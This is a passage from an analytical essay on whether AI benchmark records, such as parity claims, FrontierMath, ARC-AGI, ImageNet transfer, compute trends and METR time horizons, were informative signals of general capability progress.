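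IBM measured human error on the same test a few months later. Several people transcribed the calls independently and another checked their work. The best human error rates were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, so Microsoft's system had not reached parity by that standard, and on CallHome it made over 60% more errors than IBM's best human result. IBM also noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training recordings. Microsoft reached 5.1% on Switchboard in August 2017, so its original claim was only ten months early for that material. The claim was much further off for other speakers. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested the systems of five large companies on interviews and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

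SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs whose answers are phrases in the text. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba matched the reference answers exactly on 82.65% and 82.44% of the questions, compared with 82.30% for people. The human score came from comparing one online worker's answer with other workers' answers, so a person who marked "in 1990" where the others had marked "1990" was counted as wrong. On the test's other measure, which gives credit for overlapping words, people still led by more than 2 points.

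Other tests had already shown how fragile such systems were. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph, and the average overlap score of 16 published systems fell from 75% to 36%. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested systems on new sets of questions. The systems kept their scores on new questions about Wikipedia, but lost an average of 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people lost little or nothing. The SQuAD scores were therefore a fair measure of how well the systems answered questions about Wikipedia, but not of how well they read other kinds of text.

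**Translation.** In 2018, Microsoft claimed human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. It defined parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference between ratings of human and machine translations. Under this definition, a small or noisy comparison is more likely to show parity because it is less likely to detect a difference that exists. Microsoft's raters also judged sentences one at a time.

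Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave some of the same material to professional translators, who preferred the machine translation in 50% of cases and the human one in 41% when judging single sentences for accuracy. When judging whole documents, they preferred the machine in 37% of cases and the human in 52%, because errors such as a name translated in two different ways only show up across sentences. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the competition, which made them simpler and easier to translate back into English. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were clearly better.

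The translation record did not lead to general capability, but advances in general language models eventually improved translation. At the field's annual competition in 2024, one such model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked first in 9 of 11 language pairs. An observer in 2018 who expected a dedicated translation system to reach that result first would have been following the wrong line of research.

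Costa recommends that researchers measuring human baselines specify who the participants are and how expert they are, give them the same tools and time as the machine, and report the uncertainty. None of the three parity claims met all of these conditions.

### OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath

When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said the model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that o3 came third, behind two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini.

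Epoch AI suggested that o3 might have scored higher in OpenAI's December test because OpenAI used more computation or better supporting software, or because the questions were different. The December test probably covered 180 problems, while Epoch AI's covered 290. If the 290 include those 180, the different questions alone can't explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, so o3 would still have scored 16% on the larger set if it had failed every added problem.

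Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had changed the model after the December demonstration to make the released version faster, cheaper and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reported. The December chart had also included a lower figure, close to what Epoch AI later found, but the announcement emphasized the higher one. OpenAI seems to have reported a real result for a system that customers never got. Released models caught up within eight months, with GPT-5 scoring about 25% in Epoch AI's own test in August 2025, so the announcement accurately forecast later progress, though it was premature as a description of a product.

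The dispute also exposed a conflict of interest. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems didn't know, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 commissioned problems and could see the solutions to all but 50 of them, which Epoch AI was setting aside. A verbal agreement barred the company from training on the material, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement and got it only around the time of the o3 announcement. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but nobody outside the company could check.

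In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update to FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If models could not have got credit for any of those problems, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the older version. All the models together had earlier solved 57%, so errors in the test may explain some of the apparent limit on what they could do. The corrections may also explain part of the rise in Tier 4 scores during 2026.

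### Did ImageNet gains carry over?

The second question is whether a system that does better on one test also does better on others. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that higher scores on one test always go with proportionally higher scores on the other, and 0 means that there is no such relationship.

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) adapted 16 networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other image classification datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other datasets was 0.96 when they retrained the whole network for the new task, and 0.99 when they retrained only its last layer. A record on ImageNet was therefore a good predictor of performance on similar tests. However, some training tricks that raised the ImageNet score made the networks' internal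 features less useful for other tasks, and on two datasets of cars and aircraft, starting from ImageNet training hardly helped.

Researchers built most of the datasets in that study to compare models, and many of the images came from the web. In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, including wildlife camera photographs, satellite images and medical scans. On several of the six, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. Varying the training images sometimes improved results where switching to a network with higher ImageNet accuracy did not.

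The two findings are consistent if ImageNet gains carried over only to tasks that resemble ImageNet, and fewer tasks resemble it closely enough than most researchers had assumed. In 2019, for example, ImageNet rankings would have been little help to a hospital choosing a network for medical images.

### A common factor in language benchmarks

Language models allow a much broader comparison, because one model can take every test. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. If n models each have a rank on two tests, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

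1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

If five models rank first to fifth on one test and second, first, third, fifth and fourth on another, four of the rank differences are 1 and the other is 0. Σd² is therefore 4, and the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8.

The median correlation across Epoch AI's pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A model that leads in mathematics therefore usually does well in other subjects, almost as reliably as it does on other mathematics tests. Some of the individual correlations are uncertain because Epoch AI accepted pairs with as few as five models in common. With only five models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

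Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A statistical method called factor analysis looks for a few hidden numbers per person, or per model, that would reproduce most of the scores, and it can summarize this pattern as a single "general factor". Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found that one such number accounted for 85% of the variation. But Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, needed three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2025 Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found a strong general factor and a smaller second one that mainly set Anthropic's Claude models apart, because they were strong as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision.

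These disagreements come partly from the choice of models and tests. A set of tests without long tasks can't show a separate ability to do long tasks. A common factor also only describes the scores, and doesn't establish that the models have one underlying ability. Developers could produce the same pattern by improving everything at once, since each new model has more data, compute and training on popular tests.

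Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used these factors to make predictions in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores for about 100 public models and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation on standard tests. They then fitted a curve linking those numbers to a model's score on another test. When fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, the curve fairly accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, such as using software over many steps, from its scores on ordinary question-answering tests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a chance association among weak models would probably not have held for GPT-4.

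### Correcting for time

Two benchmarks can correlate highly without any direct connection between them. Nearly all scores have risen over the years, so a 2026 model will usually outscore a 2023 one on both. If a pool of models spans several years, much of the correlation may reflect only the models' age, just as children's shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age.

One remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two tests agree among models of the same age. If r is the correlation between the tests, and p and q are the correlations of each test with release date, it equals

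(r − p × q) ÷ √((1 − p²) × (1 − q²))

Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 is not adjusted for release date. If two tests each correlate 0.8 with date, the adjusted figure is (0.73 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36 = 0.25, so most of the agreement would disappear. If they each correlate only 0.5 with date, it is 0.48 ÷ 0.75 = 0.64, and most of the agreement remains. A simpler method is to compare only models released within the same few months. Another is to check whether a model that improved unusually fast over its predecessor on one test also did so on the other.

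Correcting for date can also remove too much. If models get better over time because their general capability grows, then date is partly a stand-in for general capability, and the correction removes some of what the researcher wanted to measure. The uncorrected figure is suitable for judging whether today's best models are broadly better than those of 2023, but a forecaster who already expects steady progress needs the corrected one, because a new record is informative only if it adds something to what the date alone would predict.

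### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If benchmarks share a common factor, a single scale can replace many separate scores. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks in this way, and so can compare models that never took the same test. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat exams of different difficulty. The Epoch AI method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope s for each benchmark, so that the predicted score is

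1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 20 points below should score 12%. A statistical program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Doing well on a hard test raises a model's estimated capability more than doing well on an easy one. Because the tests overlap, the scale can still measure progress after any one of them is saturated.

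The index helps in judging milestones because it separates general advances from narrow ones. A model that sets a record on one test but barely moves on the index has probably improved mainly at that test. The index's weakness is that it assumes a single scale. Untrained people solve ARC's grid puzzles easily but do hardly better than chance on graduate science questions, while many language models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. Epoch AI also lists unsolved problems, such as making scores from different sources comparable and spotting accelerations that build up gradually.

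GPT-6 Astra's record score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 was about eight times that of OpenAI's previous model under the same conditions. But both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a composite measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra invented fewer facts than the previous model and did better on long office tasks, but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

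### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed ARC, a set of grid puzzles, to be a test that specialized training couldn't beat, by giving every puzzle its own rule. The design seemed to work in the first contest, in 2020, when the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program searched through combinations of hand-written operations, an approach that dominated for three years.

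General language models did worse still, going from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, while their scores on most other tests rose sharply. In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). ARC Prize, the outside organization that runs the test, had checked the model on 100 puzzles that the public couldn't see (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

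As with FrontierMath, the released o3 was weaker than the version announced in December. It scored 53% at its medium setting in April 2025, and under 3% on the harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. The December result was still evidence that something about the models had changed, because four years of scaling had barely raised ARC scores. The reasoning models of 2025 went on to improve quickly in mathematics and programming. *ARC-AGI-3* overstates the case when it calls ARC the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the change, since o1's jumps in mathematics and programming contests had also suggested it three months earlier.

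| Version | Launched | General models soon after launch | Best general model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 3% (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (all models) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) or 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra), depending on the software around the model |

The latest scores for the first two versions of ARC-AGI come from ARC Prize's leaderboard. ARC-AGI-2 uses grid puzzles like the first version, but they take more steps of reasoning to solve. More than 400 untrained people helped set its difficulty, and a typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

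#### How developers got round the design

Because each ARC puzzle is unique, models could not memorize the answers, but they could still practise on very similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes this happened, on purpose or by accident. One clue came from its testing of Google's Gemini 3, whose reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the test gives the model grids of numbers and never mentions colours.

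Later contests showed that a high ARC-AGI-2 score doesn't require a general system. The winner of the 2025 contest got 24% with a small model trained on artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 2026 a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, and that the winning team reached 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. It used an open general model, but added software in which several agents write and test programs for each puzzle and another revises their answers. A general model's ARC score is therefore better evidence of general capability than a contest entry's, but both are weaker evidence than Chollet intended.

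#### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with first-time human players, so trying everything lowers it. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar objects, and ran a million random moves on each game to check that random play couldn't get past the early levels.

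The first ARC-AGI-3 results suggested that models lacked something basic. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in spring 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, though it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics. OpenAI investigated the cause of the low score and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

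A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, as its own products do. With this setup, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet accepted general settings open to every customer as fair, but not software built for the test.

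GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with ARC Prize's standard harness, which now lets a model carry notes forward. With OpenAI's settings it scored 99.9%, and 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none". News reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

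The harness can also change which model leads. Under the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra has 70.3%, according to Faisal. With each company's own settings, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and the ARC Prize leaderboard lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Gemini 4 Argon falls from 97.5% to 49.8% without Google's settings.

Human scores on ARC-AGI-3 need the same care as the older parity claims. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, which means that people have finished every game, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize had also expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could win, but it found that Astra, with OpenAI's settings, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

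The near-zero scores of early 2026 understated what models could do, because part of the failure came from the harness making them forget information. The scores were also a poor forecast, since six months later they were close to the maximum. ARC Prize is building ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

### Which records were informative

A benchmark score is more likely to be real if the developer hasn't seen the questions and someone else runs the test. Giving the same system many unrelated tests helps to show whether the score predicts anything else.

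| Record | Questions hidden from the developer | Tested by | Breadth | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet on ImageNet, 2012 | Yes | Contest organizers | One task | The method spread, but each network stayed narrow |
| Speech parity, 2016 | No, an old public test | Microsoft | One task | Parity on one kind of call ten months later |
| SQuAD reading, 2018 | Yes | Stanford | One task | Large drops on other kinds of text |
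| Translation parity, 2018 | No, a public test | Microsoft | One task | Parity disappeared on whole documents |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Mostly | OpenAI | 42 tests | General capability kept growing |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | Yes | ARC Prize | Also mathematics, programming and science | Fast gains in reasoning models |
| o3 on FrontierMath, 2024 | No, OpenAI had most solutions | OpenAI | As above | The released model scored 10%, and GPT-5 later reached 25% |

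The most useful single fact about a benchmark record was the number of unrelated tasks on which the same system had improved. SQuAD records were a poor sign of general reading ability, even though the test had hidden questions and an outside examiner. GPT-3's results across many tests were a better forecast, although there was no outside examiner and the questions were not entirely free of contamination. The o3 row for FrontierMath also supports this, because the 25% figure was wrong for the product, but it came with gains in several other subjects and the general direction was right.

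Hidden questions and outside testing matter more when the gap between two models is small. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the figures kept changing. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was later changed to 83%. OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. A five-point lead in a company's own table is smaller than that three-hour change, but the rise in ARC scores from 5% to 75.7% is too large to be noise of that kind.

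## Trend data

A gain too large to be noise may still be in line with earlier progress, so forecasters compare a milestone with the trend before it. A milestone departs from that trend if it puts performance well above the level projected for that date, or if the rate of progress changes afterwards. Otherwise, forecasters could have predicted it by extending the trend, however famous it becomes.

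### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for jumps in 38 trends from many technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It measured each jump, or discontinuity, as the number of years by which a new result was ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose records had been rising by two units a year, and the last one, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that had passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of more than a century large.

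The winners of the ImageNet contest mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. (The usually quoted 15.3% comes from a version trained on extra images.) Its 9.4-point gain equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate but took one year, so AlexNet jumped 2.9 years ahead of the trend.

Error rates probably don't fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation on two scales that give more weight to improvements at low error rates.

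| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | AlexNet, 2012 | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Jump beyond trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, % | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years |
| Natural logarithm of the error rate | 3.339 | 3.250 | 2.797 | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.0355 | 0.0388 | 0.0610 | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 5.7 years |

None of these estimates is close to ten years, but all three depend on a single interval, from 2010 to 2011. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, AlexNet's jump would have been 6.4 years on the first scale and 11.8 on the last. If it had been one point lower, the jump would have been 1.5 years on the first scale. The contest had too few earlier results to establish how far AlexNet was ahead of schedule.

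The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 8.5% between 2010 and 2011, by 36% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and by an average of about 35% a year over the next four years, to under 3% in 2016. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a faster trend than a one-time jump. A discontinuity measure doesn't capture this because it compares a result only with earlier ones. AI Impacts noted similar changes in the rate of progress in other fields. The land speed record, for example, rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before the first jet-powered cars and by 164 a year after them.

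### Chess and other technologies

Chess had a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984 by playing them against each other on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in these ratings up to 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Deep Blue ran on purpose-built chips and was never on the list, but ordinary programs improved steadily in the years around its 1997 victory. The match was famous because a machine had beaten the human champion, which is little evidence that progress had sped up. Computer Go also had a usable trend, as Yamashita's 2011 forecast had shown.

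The largest jump in the chess ratings, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate. That year the association moved some programs to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Rating lists that kept the same hardware also jumped, but by less. A change in how progress is measured can therefore make it look faster than it was.

AI Impacts found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends. Twelve trends had a jump of more than a century that was also a clear break with the past. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in message speed, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive. But only about 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps, and the rate among trends in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends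 that seemed likely to contain jumps. Some celebrated inventions caused no jump, such as penicillin in the trend of American deaths from syphilis.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher fits to the data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a trend whose growth rate increases over time.

A forecaster should therefore start by assuming that a new AI result is not a large discontinuity. But the ten-year threshold suits bridges and ships better than AI. In a fast-improving field, ten years of progress at the current rate is enormous, and a result only two years ahead of the trend could matter a great deal.

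### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* estimated the training compute of well-known AI milestones and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which takes just over five years at that rate. If it had kept doubling roughly every two years, as it did from 1959 to 2012, it would have grown only sixfold in that time.

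OpenAI counted in petaflop/s-days. One is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 operations. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each capable of 0.00158 petaflops, and OpenAI assumed that it used a third of their capacity:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 = 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

Counting the network's operations directly gave an estimate of 0.0054. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. Some of the growth came from faster chips, but most came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and paying for them.

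The trend covers only well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were reported in enough detail to estimate that compute. It therefore measures how much compute the biggest projects used, which an appendix shows had little to do with later influence. OpenAI estimated that the first Transformers used 0.089 petaflop/s-days and the first GANs under 0.006. A ranking of 2017's milestones by compute would have put the Transformer near the bottom. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, some 20,000 times as much as the Transformer, or about 7,000 times as much using the higher Transformer estimate by Vaswani and colleagues.

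OpenAI thought the growth could continue for several more years and presented it as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute replied on AI Impacts' website.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long spending could sustain the growth in compute used by the largest AI projects. If compute grew tenfold every year while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million. From that level, the cost would reach a technology company's entire research budget of about $20 billion in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a government budget of 1% of American national income in five or six. Specialized chips might add three or four years, so the trend could last ten years at most.

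In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that if compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit of it had achieved less than they thought. If compute also drove most of the progress, then progress should slow once spending stopped growing so fast. Garfinkel also noted that people in other fields usually treat rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign.

OpenAI's trend ended even sooner than Carey's limits required. GPT-3, published 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, counting six per parameter for each token. That is roughly twice AlphaGo Zero's total, where a 3.4-month doubling time would have given over 500 times. Using a much larger set of models, Epoch AI later estimated that training compute had grown four to five times a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. That rate gives about a 2,000-fold increase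 over five years, compared with about 200,000-fold on OpenAI's trend.

Garfinkel's logic was sound, but the slowdown in capability didn't happen. Laboratories moved their largest projects from games to text, where a similar amount of compute produced a far more general system. OpenAI was right that much more capable systems were coming, although it greatly overestimated the growth in compute that would produce them. The compute trend helped predict how much developers would be willing to invest, but it was a poor guide to what any particular project would achieve.

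### Time horizons

Since 2025 forecasters have relied heavily on a measure of what models can do. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
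2. The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A curve of this kind has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With an invented k of 0.8 and a horizon of two hours, a model would succeed on 75% of half-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 21 minutes.

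GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, and success rates drop substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

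When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 all fell roughly on one exponential curve, which fitted the data much better than a straight line. But METR calculated the early horizons years after those models appeared, so no forecaster could have used the curve to predict GPT-4.

In January 2026 METR issued a revised task set with more long tasks and estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. At that rate it grows about sevenfold a year, compared with just over threefold at the older rate. Part of the difference comes from the new tasks. Costa compared the seven models measured on both sets and found that a doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Seven models are too few to determine the conversion precisely, and Costa estimated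 that detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 31.

METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best models were close to that limit by then.

### The speed-up of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October 2024. Both dates are close to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model.

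Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted new results, since a line with a bend will usually fit past data better than a straight one. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the following months, then added one more result and repeated the process. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best on three of the four measures tested: the capabilities index, the time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

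Epoch AI later updated this for the capabilities index with data up to September 2026, and estimated a rise of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. In September 2024 the trend line for reasoning models started at 137.3, while the line for other models stood at 132.6. By AI Impacts' measure, this gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, far short of ten years. The steeper slope had a larger effect, because by June 2026 the best model scored 162.5, while the old line would have reached only about 144. That put the frontier almost three years ahead of the earlier trend.

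The first analysis dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1 was released. The method may explain some of that gap, because it fits a line that can bend but not jump. If progress jumped in September and then sped up, the line would have to bend too early to reach the later points. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the other line in February 2024.

The scores of non-reasoning models suggest that progress sped up before o1's release. The best of these models gained almost nothing between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5, nearly twice their average rate. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the flat year may be partly an artefact. Other changes at about the same time included more reinforcement learning in general and more computation when models answer. The release of o1 was the clearest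 public sign of the faster progress, but probably not the whole cause.

The acceleration may also be limited mostly to programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and developers can train on the results. The three measures that showed it depend mainly on these fields. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. However, WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no other tools, and Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a speed-up could have been hard to detect.

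The measures aren't independent evidence, either. In an earlier study, Epoch AI built a similar index from 38 benchmarks and fitted a formula linking it to METR's horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is the model's score on that index. GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives a horizon of about three hours, close to the measured 2 hours 17 minutes, and GPT-4's score of 1.60 gives under four minutes. On models left out of the fitting, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. The index and the horizon both rise over time, which inflates these percentages, but a speed-up in one would be expected to appear in the other.

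Of the announced milestones, o1 is the most likely to have marked a change in general progress. Someone who extended the trend in 2023 and 2024 results and ignored o1 would have badly underestimated the models of 2026.

### Compute and algorithms as predictors

Progress depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as training compute. In the same study, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, somewhat faster than earlier estimates. That would make efficiency gains slightly more important than the growth in compute, which was four- to fivefold a year.

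Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. According to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic staff have said that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter there noted that because the figure covers only "most" models, the largest could have used more.

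OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute would have reached 10^26 operations in mid-2020. Carey's typical estimate for simulating a human brain through 18 years of childhood, one possible benchmark for human-level AI, was about 6 × 10^26 operations. Some of the best models in the world in 2026 were trained with a sixth of that or less, so forecasts based on compute passing a fixed total would have been too late.

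Compute still matters, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR credited AI itself with 80% of that acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, using a model in which

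software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone, including work done by AI, raises progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If it does, some of the gain that looks like AI's contribution comes from the extra chips. If this is right, algorithmic progress depends partly on compute that isn't counted in any model's training total.

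The loss on text, the best predictor in 2020, has also become less complete because it measures pretraining but not reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale.

### Missing data

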